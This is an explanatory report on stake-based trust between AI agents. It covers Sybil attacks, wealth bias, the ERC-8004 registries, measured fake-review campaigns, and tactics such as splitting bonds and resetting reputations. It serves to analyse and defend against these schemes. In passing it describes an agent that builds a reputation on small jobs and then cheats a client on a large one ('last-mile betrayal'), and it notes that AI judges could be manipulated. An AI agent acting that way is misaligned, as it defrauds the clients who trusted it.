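# Sybil attacks and wealth bias in stake-based trust for AI agents

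## What is stake-based trust between AI agents?

Stake-based trust is an arrangement in which an AI agent or its operator deposits assets and loses them if the agent misbehaves. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches for information, writes and runs code, and buys and sells services with little supervision. Researchers and developers propose such deposits for markets in which agents deal with strangers. Two agents may have no employer or history in common, and no common authority vouches for either. A deposit gives the client a reason to deal anyway, because the other party has something to lose.

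In this report, an operator is the person, firm or program that controls one or more agents and owns what they stake. An identity is the name or cryptographic key by which others know an agent, and one operator may hold many identities. The stake is the locked deposit, and slashing means taking some or all of it as a penalty.

Stake-based schemes raise two main concerns. One is the Sybil attack, in which an operator gains an advantage by posing as many independent participants, for instance by reviewing its own agent under fifty names. The other is wealth bias. A deposit large enough to deter a poor operator from misconduct may mean little to a rich one, and may keep the poor one out of the market altogether. The central question is whether a scheme can resist fake identities without letting money decide who is trusted.

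### From deposit to verdict

Suppose an insurance broker's agent needs a pricing model run over 10,000 old claims. An agent it has never dealt with offers to do the job for $120, payable on delivery. Running the model would cost the second agent's operator $100 in computing time, leaving $20 of profit. The operator could instead skip the run, send back plausible numbers and keep the whole $120. The broker's agent could not tell from the numbers that they were made up, and a full check would mean doing the job again.

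So the client asks for a stake. Before the work starts, the worker's operator locks $200 in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it only under the conditions in its code. The worker then delivers its result and collects the fee, but the $200 stays locked for a challenge period, during which the client or anyone else may dispute the result. If nobody does, the contract returns the stake. Otherwise, an adjudicator (a program, a panel, a vote of token holders or an AI judge) decides whether the worker broke the rules. If it did, the stake is slashed; if not, the operator gets it back.

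Developers have built versions of this sequence. In *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum Magicians forum thread about a proposed standard for agents, the makers of AgentChain describe one for computing jobs. The contract holds the client's payment in escrow until the job is settled. The worker locks collateral and returns its result with a cryptographic fingerprint that commits the worker to one particular computation. The challenge period lasts 24 hours, or up to 48 if the network is congested.

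A blockchain is far too slow and expensive to repeat a computation of four billion steps, so in a dispute the contract makes the two sides narrow down their disagreement. Each round divides the disputed stretch into smaller parts, and they pick the one where their records diverge. After 11 rounds a single step remains, which the contract can check. The winner collects both bonds and the escrowed payment. A challenger therefore risks money too, which ought to discourage frivolous disputes.

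This works only where two honest runs of the same job must give the same answer. A translation or a market report has no single step that a contract could check. For such work, a two-person team describes AgentBond in the same thread. Its reviewers compare the client's request, the script the agent ran and the delivered output, and a two-out-of-three majority decides the outcome. One transaction then updates the escrowed fee, the bond and the agent's reputation score, and a slashed bond goes to the client as compensation. The accounts of AgentChain and AgentBond both come from their developers. AgentBond and the adapter that connects AgentChain to the proposed standard were each running on a test network, where the tokens have no real value.

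In every version, the penalty comes after the misconduct. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that a stake cannot prevent a single catastrophic action if detection and judgment come later. For the same reason, the stake has to stay locked for at least as long as misconduct may take to surface. AgentChain's register of watchers, the parties who look out for bad results, has an unbonding period, which is a delay between asking for a stake back and receiving it. Without this delay, an operator could cheat and withdraw its deposit before the misconduct was discovered.

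### Three uses of stake

The word "stake" covers at least three different devices, and fake identities and wealth affect each of them differently.

A registration stake is a deposit that an operator must make for each identity before that identity can take part. *ERC-8259*, a draft proposal for an agent registry, lists this among its options for Sybil resistance, with collateral posted at registration and slashed for malicious behaviour. If each identity needs a $50 deposit, a thousand fake ones tie up $50,000, though an operator who is never caught eventually gets the money back. The deposit also keeps out poor operators, since a newcomer with $30 cannot register even one identity.

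A task bond is a deposit for a particular job, usually scaled to the job's value, like the $200 in the broker's example. The worker has $200 at risk on this job whatever name it uses and however many other identities its operator holds. But if new identities cost little, the operator can drop a disgraced name after a slashing and return under a new one. This report calls that an identity reset, and the literature also calls it whitewashing. The lost bond is then the only punishment, because no bad reputation follows the operator. Hu and Rong also warn of "Sybil splitting", in which an operator spreads its risk across many small identities. Wealth limits how much work an operator can accept. An operator with $1,000 can carry five $200 bonds at a time, while one with $150 cannot take the broker's job at all, however honest and capable its agent is.

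Stake-weighted influence gives more votes, work or visibility to identities with more stake. The deposit here need not back any particular job. *Agent-to-Agent Trust*, a post on a project's discussion forum, describes how Intuition, a project building trust infrastructure, applies the idea. People put money behind their statements about others, and statements with more money behind them count for more. The post defends the weights as a sign of real conviction, and also lists "the plutocracy problem" and Sybil resistance among the open problems of such systems.

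Sybil attacks and wealth bias are hard to separate in stake-based trust. If votes are strictly proportional to stake, $10,000 buys the same number of votes under one name as under a hundred names with $100 each, so an operator gains nothing by splitting its stake. Splitting is useless because the rule counts only dollars, which also means that an operator with a hundred times the money gets a hundred times the votes. A rule of one vote per identity removes the rich operator's advantage, at least until it starts buying identities, but it gives anybody with fifty names fifty votes.

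Whether staking prevents Sybil attacks therefore depends on how the stake is used. Voting in strict proportion to stake does prevent them. Entry deposits do so only to the extent that they are large compared with what an extra identity can earn. Task bonds mostly don't address the problem, because they make cheating on a job costly but don't reveal how many operators are behind the bidders. Whether staking favours the rich also depends on how the stake is used. Voting weighted by stake necessarily favours them, while a modest task bond may exclude hardly anybody.

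### When a stake deters

For task bonds there is a simple condition for when cheating does not pay:

p × λ × S ≥ G

S is the stake, and G is the gain from misconduct, meaning how much more the operator earns by cheating once than by working honestly. The detection probability p is the chance that somebody notices the misconduct, proves it and has it penalised, and λ is the fraction of the stake that slashing takes. A cheating operator's average loss, pλS, has to be at least as large as G.

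In the broker's example, an honest run leaves the operator $20 and a fake one leaves it $120, so G = $100. If half of all fake runs are detected and penalized (p = 0.5) and the penalty is the entire stake (λ = 1), the condition becomes 0.5 × 1 × S ≥ $100, so S must be at least $200. If the penalty were only half the stake, the operator would have to put up $400. If the penalty were the whole stake but only one fake run in ten were penalized, the operator would need to stake $1,000 for a job that pays $120. If fake runs were never penalized (p = 0), no stake would be large enough to deter them.

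These figures apply if a cheating worker keeps its fee. When the client's payment is held in escrow, as in AgentChain, a worker who loses the dispute also loses the fee, so the risk of losing it provides part of the deterrence that the stake would otherwise have to provide.

The condition assumes an operator who cares about money, compares averages and cheats once, but not every attacker behaves this way. Hu and Rong write that a stake performs poorly against adversaries who are willing to lose their deposit to do damage, and also where the gain from cheating exceeds the largest possible slash. In the second case, cheating is profitable on average even when detection is certain, because neither p nor λ can be more than 1 and the expected penalty therefore can't exceed S. They also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds a reputation by doing many small jobs honestly and then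 cheats on a large one. G jumps while S stays at the level that suited the small jobs. A bond that rises with the value of each job prevents this mismatch.

The formula has no term for how many identities the operator holds or how rich the operator is. An operator with $300 and one with $3 million face the same inequality over the same $200 stake, so in expected value the stake deters both equally. But taking part is riskier for the first operator, which is staking most of what it has and may decline the job because a mistaken verdict would ruin it. The second would hardly notice the loss.

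### Who proposes stakes for AI agents

Hu and Rong's November 2025 paper is the most systematic comparison of stake with its alternatives. It sorts the ways one agent can come to trust another into six models. Under Brief, an agent shows signed credentials, such as a certificate of identity. Claim is whatever the agent states about itself, without outside checking. Proof is cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or what code it ran. Stake is the deposit. Reputation collects ratings and past results. Constraint limits what the agent can do, for example by confining it to a sandbox, so that less depends on its good behaviour.

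For stake they list four weaknesses:

- It requires robust detection of misbehaviour.
- It carries a Sybil risk if identities are cheap.
- It may favour wealthy agents.
- Participants can game it if the stakes are set at the wrong level.

Hu and Rong based the list on an analysis of designs, without running experiments or measuring a market. It covers both the Sybil problem and the wealth problem but doesn't say how much fixing one worsens the other. They recommend "progressive staking", in which bonds grow with an agent's privileges and the harm it could do. Reading public data would need no bond, and a small, reversible payment would need a small refundable one. For high-stakes actions, the stake or insurance should match the worst-case loss. In life-critical settings, liability should extend beyond the agent's stake to the insurance of the organisation behind it. To keep identities from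 being too easy to create, they suggest requiring entry deposits, credentials, or keys that already have a history.

They also suggest that slashing gives language-model agents "an economic learning signal", since repeated penalties create an incentive to adopt safer prompts and self-checks. This seems right about operators but doubtful about the agents, because the money belongs to the operator, and a model whose prompts and weights stay the same after a slashing will behave as it did before. A stake changes an agent's behavior to the extent that a person or training process responds to the loss.

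The other prominent proposal came from Google DeepMind a month later. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that general intelligence first emerges from a network of narrower agents that trade and delegate work, rather than from one powerful system. Safety would then depend on the rules of the market between the agents, and the paper proposes a stake requirement as one of many such rules. An agent would have to place a bond in escrow before accepting high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would automatically pay the bond to an insurance pool or the harmed party.

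Hu and Rong argue that punishing only deliberate malice leaves careless harm unpunished, while punishing accidents may scare off honest participants. Because the DeepMind bond also covers negligence, it accepts more of the risk of deterring honest participants. It also relies heavily on the overseer, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that the AI judges that would assess ordinary contracts need protection against manipulation and should come from independent bodies. They do not specify the size of the bond.

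Unlike the broker's market, theirs would also require every agent, including those that other agents help to create, to have a persistent cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it could enter. If that worked, an operator could still run a hundred agents but would find it hard to pass them off as belonging to different owners, so the stake would no longer have to protect against fake identities. The market would need a central directory and somebody to verify the owners, which is the common authority that open markets lack.

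### ERC-8004 and x402

The open-market version is most developed on Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs smart contracts. *ERC-8004*, the proposed Ethereum standard discussed in the forum thread, defines three public registries. The Identity Registry issues each agent a token that points to a file with its description and contact addresses. The token's owner can transfer it. The Reputation Registry records feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks. An agent names a validator and supplies the data needed to verify a job, and the validator responds with a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed).

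Stake would come in through this last registry. Under the standard, some validators stake money and rerun the job, so the checker's money may be at risk as well as the worker's. Other validation methods include cryptographic proofs and attestations from sealed hardware. The registry holds no deposits. Ethereum leaves incentives and slashing to the separate protocols that validators use, and systems such as AgentChain and AgentBond are meant to provide them.

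Payments are separate too. x402, named after the web's status code 402 ("payment required"), is a method for paying inside an ordinary web request. When an agent asks a server for something, the server replies with that code. The agent then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and repeats its request with the payment attached. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a service for looking up registered agents, sells access to its data this way to anyone with a suitable wallet, without sign-up. In this basic flow, the money moves with the request, so an adjudicator has nothing to withhold or slash. A client can attach proof of an x402 payment to its feedback, which shows that money changed hands but not that the work was good.

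Stake-based trust doesn't require a blockchain; a bank or a platform could hold a bond just as well. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that the crypto community still has to show with numbers what its payment systems offer agents over centralised alternatives.

The Validation Registry, the part of ERC-8004 meant for stake-backed checks, has lagged behind the rest of the standard. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the standard on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May and found no Validation Registry on any of the three main networks. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders, and flagged a majority of reviewers on each chain as coordinated Sybils. Quicknode's reference page *Contract addresses + ABIs*, last updated on 26 April, explains that the registry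 was running only on test networks while the working group finished the procedure for hardware attestations. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that its own blockchain had joined the standard, and listed main-network addresses only for the identity and reputation registries. That is weak evidence about the other chains, but it is consistent with the Validation Registry still being in testing while agents could already register and collect ratings on the main networks.

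## How cheap are agent identities, and how widely are they abused?

Anyone who can pay a transaction fee can register an agent under ERC-8004, then review it from a second wallet. A client that finds fifty good reviews has to guess how many operators wrote them. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that in a large open system with no trusted authority, a test can practically never establish whether different identities belong to different operators.

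### Douceur's result

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one bad machine can't destroy it, but this fails if the same attacker owns all the machines. His model deliberately favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. An attack that works under those conditions should work at least as well in a real network.

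Without anyone to vouch for them, two parties can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For instance, a client could send every identity a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute to solve, and require all the answers within that minute. Douceur's first lemma shows that in any such test, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can pass as ρ participants. In a network that admits laptops, an attacker with the computing power of 500 laptops can therefore get 500 identities. Harder puzzles don't help, because they would exclude the laptops before they stopped the attacker.

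The client also has to test all identities at the same time. If it tests them one after another, an attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzles for any number of identities. Storage tests are an exception, because the client can require each identity to store a large block of data and repeatedly ask for random pieces of it. The attacker then has to keep that disk space occupied for as long as it wants to keep the identity, but so do honest participants.

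Letting participants vouch for one another makes Sybil attacks easier. Suppose a client accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who gets q identities through the tests can then vouch for as many more as it wants. If the honest participants don't coordinate their tests, even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain from vouching by presenting a different identity to each group of q honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants.

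Douceur proves his lemmas within a model, but his further claim that large networks can't meet the conditions for safety is a judgement about practice. Participants would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to run its tests simultaneously, and each newcomer would need more vouchers than there are bad parties. The judgement is hard to dispute when one participant has a laptop and another has a data centre. Douceur adds that systems that seem to have no central authority often depend on a hidden one. For example, a network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses.

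He didn't consider money as a resource, but a locked deposit works much like occupied disk space, because $50 backing one identity can't back another at the same time. A stake can therefore solve the timing problem. But the first lemma still applies to money, so an operator with 500 times the money of the poorest admitted participant can hold 500 identities. Raising the deposit excludes the poorest first.

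### Why software agents are a harder case than people

Douceur observed that methods for establishing human identities online generally depend on some direct contact in the physical world. A person can show a passport in person, but an agent has no body to present. An exact copy of an agent also has all the skills and stored memories of the original.

Somebody who runs fifty fake accounts by hand also has to write fifty reviews and remember which account claimed what, so the effort grows with the number of accounts. An operator can start fifty copies of an agent with one command and run them all at once. Running a language model costs money, but a short script is enough to post a score to a registry. Tests of computing power are weak here as well, because an operator can rent 500 machines for just the minute the test takes.

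A strict rule of one identity per operator would work poorly, because a firm may reasonably run separate agents for translation, bookkeeping and customer service, and clients need to rate them separately.

### What the registries contain

The most detailed evidence on actual agent identities comes from Xiong and colleagues. They collected every event from the standard's identity and reputation registries, from its launch to 13 May 2026, on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two cheaper blockchains that run the same kind of contracts. They also collected the files that registrations and reviews pointed to, along with data on transaction fees and x402 payments.

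The study counted 173,473 registrations: 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain, 50,985 on Base and 32,343 on Ethereum. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a description of the agent, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that declared at least one service. Even these agents, around 12,000 in total, may not all work, since an operator can declare a service that never answers. But an empty registration isn't necessarily abuse, because people reserve identities much as they reserve web domains.

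Ownership was very concentrated on Ethereum and Base, where the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% and 54.9% of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% owned only 12.1%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one party owns everything, was 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain.

BNB Smart Chain probably did not have the healthiest market, even though its agent identities were spread evenly across wallets. Nobody knows how many operators hold those wallets. A single template text, describing an AI-driven trading agent, accounts for 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that chain. Thousands of people may have used the same sign-up tool, or a few operators may have used thousands of wallets each, in which case many of the apparent owners are fake and ownership is less equal than it looks. On other chains, part of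 the concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their users. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to other addresses.

### The price of a review

The median fee for submitting one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. A reviewer needs no stake, no registration and no previous dealings with the agent. The contract rejects only reviews from the agent's registered owner or authorised operators, and an owner can avoid this by funding a new wallet and reviewing from there. A thousand reviews cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base, plus the small transfers that fund the wallets.

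One review is often enough. The registry's built-in summary of an agent's feedback is a plain average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and clients trust agents that average at least τ. An agent with n ratings and an average of m, below τ, then needs

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings to reach the threshold, rounded up. With four ratings averaging 88 and a threshold of 90, k is 0.8, so a single extra rating of 100 lifts the average to 90.4. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to feedback that appeared to use a 100-point scale. At a threshold of 90, the median agent on each chain needed one more perfect rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

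The contract doesn't cap scores at 100. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Exploiting this design flaw takes no fake identities, and a cap combined with a median would remove it. Even with that fix, an attacker could use fake identities to match all 1,552 ratings for about $4 at the Base price. The standard includes a warning against averaging everybody's feedback and leaves clients to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

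Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of manipulation with the possible reward by looking at the x402 payments that Base agents had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the price of a review, and the mean was $16.74. An attacker would probably not lock up a large bond to gain $0.70, but the attack can still be profitable when a review costs about a quarter of a cent.

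### Finding Sybils by their first funder

A new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it money for fees before it can post a review. Xiong and colleagues used these first payments to look for reviewers under common control. They traced each reviewer to the address that first funded it, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on back to a root, and grouped reviewers with the same root, even across chains. They counted only ordinary wallets as funders because they treated smart contracts as shared infrastructure. Finally, they recalculated every agent's score without the feedback from flagged reviewers.

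| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback afterwards | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The 59.2% in the BNB Smart Chain column is only 45 of 76 reviewers, though those 45 wallets wrote nearly all the feedback on the chain.

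Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged reviews' effect on scores varied by chain. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents that declared a service, as one would expect if operators were promoting their own products. On BNB Smart Chain they had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they had barely changed them. The results on those two chains fit indiscriminate automated scoring better than self-promotion.

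Wallets with the same funder don't always belong to the same operator. Many people fill their first wallet by withdrawing from a cryptocurrency exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one address. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts but state no rule for excluding exchange wallets, which are often ordinary accounts rather than smart contracts. Tracing the money back to a root adds to the problem, since a longer chain has more chances of ending at an exchange. A company may also fund its employees' wallets, and a platform may give every new user a few cents for fees. A monitoring service might use several wallets to check whether agents respond, without hiding that it operates them all.

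The researchers don't report testing their method on wallets whose owners are known, so the rate of false accusations is unknown. They call a linked group a "candidate coordinated campaign" when describing the method, but omit that qualification in the abstract. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, keeps the word "candidate" in its discussion of the results, which seems the right way to read the percentages.

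In the biggest groups, the reviewers' behaviour makes it unlikely that they are unrelated customers of the same exchange. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers linked by one funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. They wrote 6,295 of those reviews in a single 24-hour period, and nearly three-quarters of the scores were exactly 70. In a smaller group on Ethereum, nine reviewers wrote 90 reviews of just three agents and gave a perfect score 89% of the time.

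The method would also miss the most blatant group in the study, 80 wallets on Base that one operator funded through a smart contract, because it ignores contracts as funders. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found the operator by tracing the funding transactions separately. An operator could also avoid detection by withdrawing from several exchanges or by buying old wallets with unrelated histories. The method cannot catch bribed reviewers either, because they are different people. The true rate of Sybil reviewing could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged shares.

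Even if every shared funder were innocent, a client could learn very little from the ratings about how agents had treated paying customers. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came without any sign of a payment or a completed task. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no transfer of the kind that x402 payments use. A reviewer can attach a proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check it, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the Base feedback that included one.

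### What follows for stakes

The study measures abuse in a system where identities are nearly free and reviews need no stake, so it can't show whether stakes would have worked. The closest comparison it offers is between fees on different chains. A review cost about twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and Ethereum had far fewer reviews and a much smaller share of flagged feedback. Perhaps a few cents were enough to deter bulk reviewers. But the chains also differ in their users and platforms, and Ethereum's share of flagged reviewers was higher than BNB Smart Chain's. A fee also differs from a stake because an honest reviewer never gets it back.

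Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing a score rise with the value the score controls. Changing a rating that directs $10,000 of work should cost much more than changing one that directs $0.70. They suggest that reviewers could put up a stake that they lose if their review is successfully disputed, or that a review's weight could depend on how much the reviewer has paid in settled transactions. They did not build or test either method.

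Weighting by payments is vulnerable to operators that pay themselves, since they keep the money. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, shows what this can look like. On 4 December 2025, one x402 payment contract on Base recorded 2,544 payments worth $103,687. Much of the total came from a sum of $9,997 that passed from address to address, splitting in half at each step. At least 42% of the day's volume was the same dollars counted again. If payments earned influence, circulating money this way could buy a lot of influence for little more than the fees. Requiring a stake avoids this particular problem, but somebody then has to decide which reviews are dishonest.

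### Newer counts

Registrations have grown quickly since May. Jin and Chen analysed 386,665 identities in their June study, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 on 16 chains, from 321,100 addresses, by 1 September, and Zhang and colleagues put the figure above 550,000 by October.

Most of the growth was on BNB Smart Chain, where registrations rose from 90,145 in May to 324,450 in September while feedback records rose from 29,444 to 29,626. The two research teams may have counted slightly differently, but it is hard to believe that 234,000 new agents were finding customers when fewer than 200 new reviews appeared. Across all 16 chains, 21,872 addresses had written the 505,567 feedback entries, and a single address had written every entry on the Gnosis chain.

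Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways the registries fill up. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each. They consider this consistent with airdrop farming, which means using many wallets to collect the free tokens that crypto projects sometimes give to each address. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each.

A limit on registrations per address would stop the pattern seen on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Smart Chain. Shen and colleagues add that registration fees, and checks that each account belongs to a different human, would not stop the Avalanche pattern. Their claim about fees holds only if each address pays once. A fee or deposit for every registration would affect both patterns, and they recommend bonds against registrations as one way to make identities costly. A $50 deposit per identity would have tied up $16.2 million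 for the registrations on BNB Smart Chain alone.

None of these counts covers a registry that requires a deposit. Zhang and colleagues tested a different defence, in which agents have finite amounts of trust in one another and a payment can only pass along a chain with enough trust left. In tests with up to 10,000 synthetic Sybil identities, clients' possible losses stayed within the intended limit. However, the researchers designed the attackers themselves, and the tests did not involve a live market.

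## How do cheap identities defeat a stake?

A deposit makes each identity more expensive, but an operator with many identities may be able to recover the deposits, post smaller ones, or keep most of the money out of reach of penalties. How well these tactics work depends on the rules for refunds, bond sizes, ratings and penalties.

### Recycling a refundable deposit

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which agents vote on how to divide joint projects, called missions, into tasks and then compete for the tasks. For missions with real money at risk, it sets each agent's registration stake at 10% of the mission's value, so ten identities lock up the full value. The paper puts the cost of a ten-identity attack on a $100,000 mission at about $100,000.

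However, an operator who locks $100,000 hasn't spent it. In the draft code, an agent that leaves with no mission in progress gets its whole registration stake back. If the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, locking $10,000 for a week costs

$10,000 × 0.05 × 7/365 ≈ $9.60

Ten identities therefore cost the operator about $96 a week and provide ten votes, because each agent has one vote regardless of its stake. Afterwards, the operator can use the same $100,000 to back ten more identities in another mission.

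Ruan and Zhang recognise that honest workers' task bonds are locked rather than lost, and they count the forgone interest as the cost. But they describe an attacker's registration stakes as sunk capital because the attacker can't withdraw them and keep attacking. That is true, but an attacker that stops loses little by waiting a week to withdraw its stakes.

The listed penalties apply to the bonds for individual tasks. For instance, a missed deadline costs 50 units, and an agent whose fault aborts a mission loses its whole bond. The draft contract that holds the registration stakes shows no function for slashing them. A human panel can ban an agent, but the ban function doesn't take the agent's stake, and the refund function doesn't check for a ban. A finished contract could easily close this gap.

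A deposit deters extra identities far more when the operator risks losing it. Suppose each extra identity earns its operator $100 in a week. If the only cost is interest at 5% a year, the deposit would have to exceed $104,000 per identity to make this unprofitable. With a 10% chance of losing the whole deposit, about $1,000 is enough. But the operator can lose the deposit only after someone proves an offence, and casting a vote is not an offence in itself. The rules would have to forbid one operator from voting under several names, and an adjudicator would have to establish who owns the names.

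AgentCity ties every agent to a human owner, which would expose the ten identities if the link were reliable. But the registration code checks only that the owner address field isn't empty. The remaining checks are left to the Registrar, a system-run agent that Ruan and Zhang treat as trusted.

A non-refundable fee doesn't require proof of misconduct or ownership. A $100 fee would cancel the $100 gain, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

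### Splitting work under progressive bonds

Hu and Rong's "progressive staking" requires larger bonds from agents that could do more harm, so that newcomers can start cheaply. Suppose a $100 job needs a $1 bond and a $10,000 job needs a $10,000 bond. An operator that takes a hundred $100 jobs under a hundred names is entrusted with $10,000 of clients' work, the same as with the single large job, but posts only $100 in bonds.

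Both bonds fit the formula B(v) = v²/10,000, where v is the value of the job. If an operator divides work worth v equally among k identities, its total bond is

k × (v/k)²/10,000 = B(v)/k

Every additional identity therefore reduces the total. If the market set the bond job by job, the operator wouldn't need the extra names, because one identity could take all hundred jobs. A more careful market would add up each identity's open jobs and charge the bond on the sum, and the operator uses the hundred names to get around that rule.

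Making the bond strictly proportional to the value of the work removes the gain from splitting it across identities. At a fixed rate c, jobs worth v₁, v₂ and so on need a total bond of c × (v₁ + v₂ + …), however many names the operator uses. At $1 of bond per $1 of work, an operator with $10,000 of work has to lock $10,000 under one name or many. Only a fixed rate has this effect, because operators gain by splitting their work if the rate rises with the size of the job and by combining it under one name if the rate falls. Ruan and Zhang's formula for task stakes is proportional in this way. If an agent could capture a quarter of a mission's value through a task, the task needs a quarter of the bond that would be required if the agent could capture all of it.

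But no fixed rate can set a $1 bond for the $100 job and a $10,000 bond for the $10,000 job. At $1 of bond per $1 of job value, the newcomer's first job needs a $100 bond, a hundred times what it needed before. At one cent per $1, the newcomer's bond stays at $1, but the large job's bond is only $100.

Adding a registration deposit to the progressive bonds doesn't help much unless the deposit is very large. With a deposit of $10 per identity, the operator would choose 32 identities rather than a hundred, and would lock $632.50 in total instead of the $10,010 it would need under one name. Splitting stops reducing the total locked only when the registration deposit reaches $5,000, half the large bond. A deposit that large is a much worse barrier for newcomers than the proportional bond.

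The attack also assumes that cheating on a hundred small jobs is worth as much as cheating on one large one, which is not always true. An agent with access to a company's whole payroll can probably do more damage than a hundred agents that each see one payslip. In that case, a steeper bond for the large job reflects a difference in risk, and an operator that splits its work gives up some of what it could steal.

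### Dropping a bad name

An operator whose agent has lost a bond and earned bad reviews can return under a new name. In AgentCity's draft code, the agent may not need a new address. If it leaves without having been banned, the contract returns its deposit and deletes its reputation. It can then register again from the same address with a score of 500 out of 1,000, the same as any new agent. A ban would block that address, but the operator could register from another one.

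Resetting a bad reputation can be worth a lot. AgentCity ranks bids by a score weighted 60% on reputation, adjusted for how well the agent's skills fit the task, and 40% on price. For an agent with the right skills, resetting its reputation from 150 to 500 improves its bid as much as cutting its price by 52.5% of the task's budget. On a $10,000 task that is $5,250, compared with $9.60 of interest on a week's deposit.

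*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much the possibility of such resets hurts everyone else. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done but not who is behind it.

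When names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain because the other players can punish a cheat by cheating it for one round, and it loses more than it gained. When new names are free, the cheat can keep its gain and return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after anybody's first offence, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat by mistake, and then nobody cooperates again.

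What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it and cooperate anyway. The dues must be high enough that a cheat loses at least as much by starting again as it gained. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Averaged over all the players, the loss compared with full cooperation is

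α / (2 − α)

This is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better. Players have to treat honest newcomers worse than honest veterans, because cheats who have just changed their names would benefit from any kindness to newcomers.

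AgentCity's starting score of 500 is fairly generous, which makes a reset attractive. If new agents started at zero, no operator could improve its score by registering again, but every honest newcomer would have to outbid established agents despite having a score of zero.

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging newcomers for identities instead of treating them badly. The fee can restore full cooperation if money matters equally to everyone. In their counterexample, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and a tenth of the players leave each round. A player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect about 10 points from honest play, so a poor player won't pay more than 10 for an identity. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of needing another identity for the next round. The fee has to be about 111 to cancel that gain, so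 any fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating also keeps poor players out.

A footnote in the paper mentions a bond, similar to the registration stake, that the owner of each new name posts and forfeits for bad behaviour. Friedman and Resnick see an advantage in fees because a bond needs a central authority to decide what counts as bad behaviour. Smart contracts can now hold a bond without such an authority, but somebody still has to make that decision. A bond is easier on honest newcomers than a fee because they get it back, but they still need the money up front.

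Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person a single special name for each marketplace. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a name without learning which person uses it. People could still take any number of ordinary names, but nobody would trust those. Cheats couldn't start over, and honest newcomers wouldn't have to go through a period of distrust or pay an entry fee. But the intermediary has to be able to tell people apart, so this brings back the trusted authority that Douceur thought a large system would need. For AI agents, the special name would have to belong to the operator, with all its agents linked to it.

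### Building a record on small jobs

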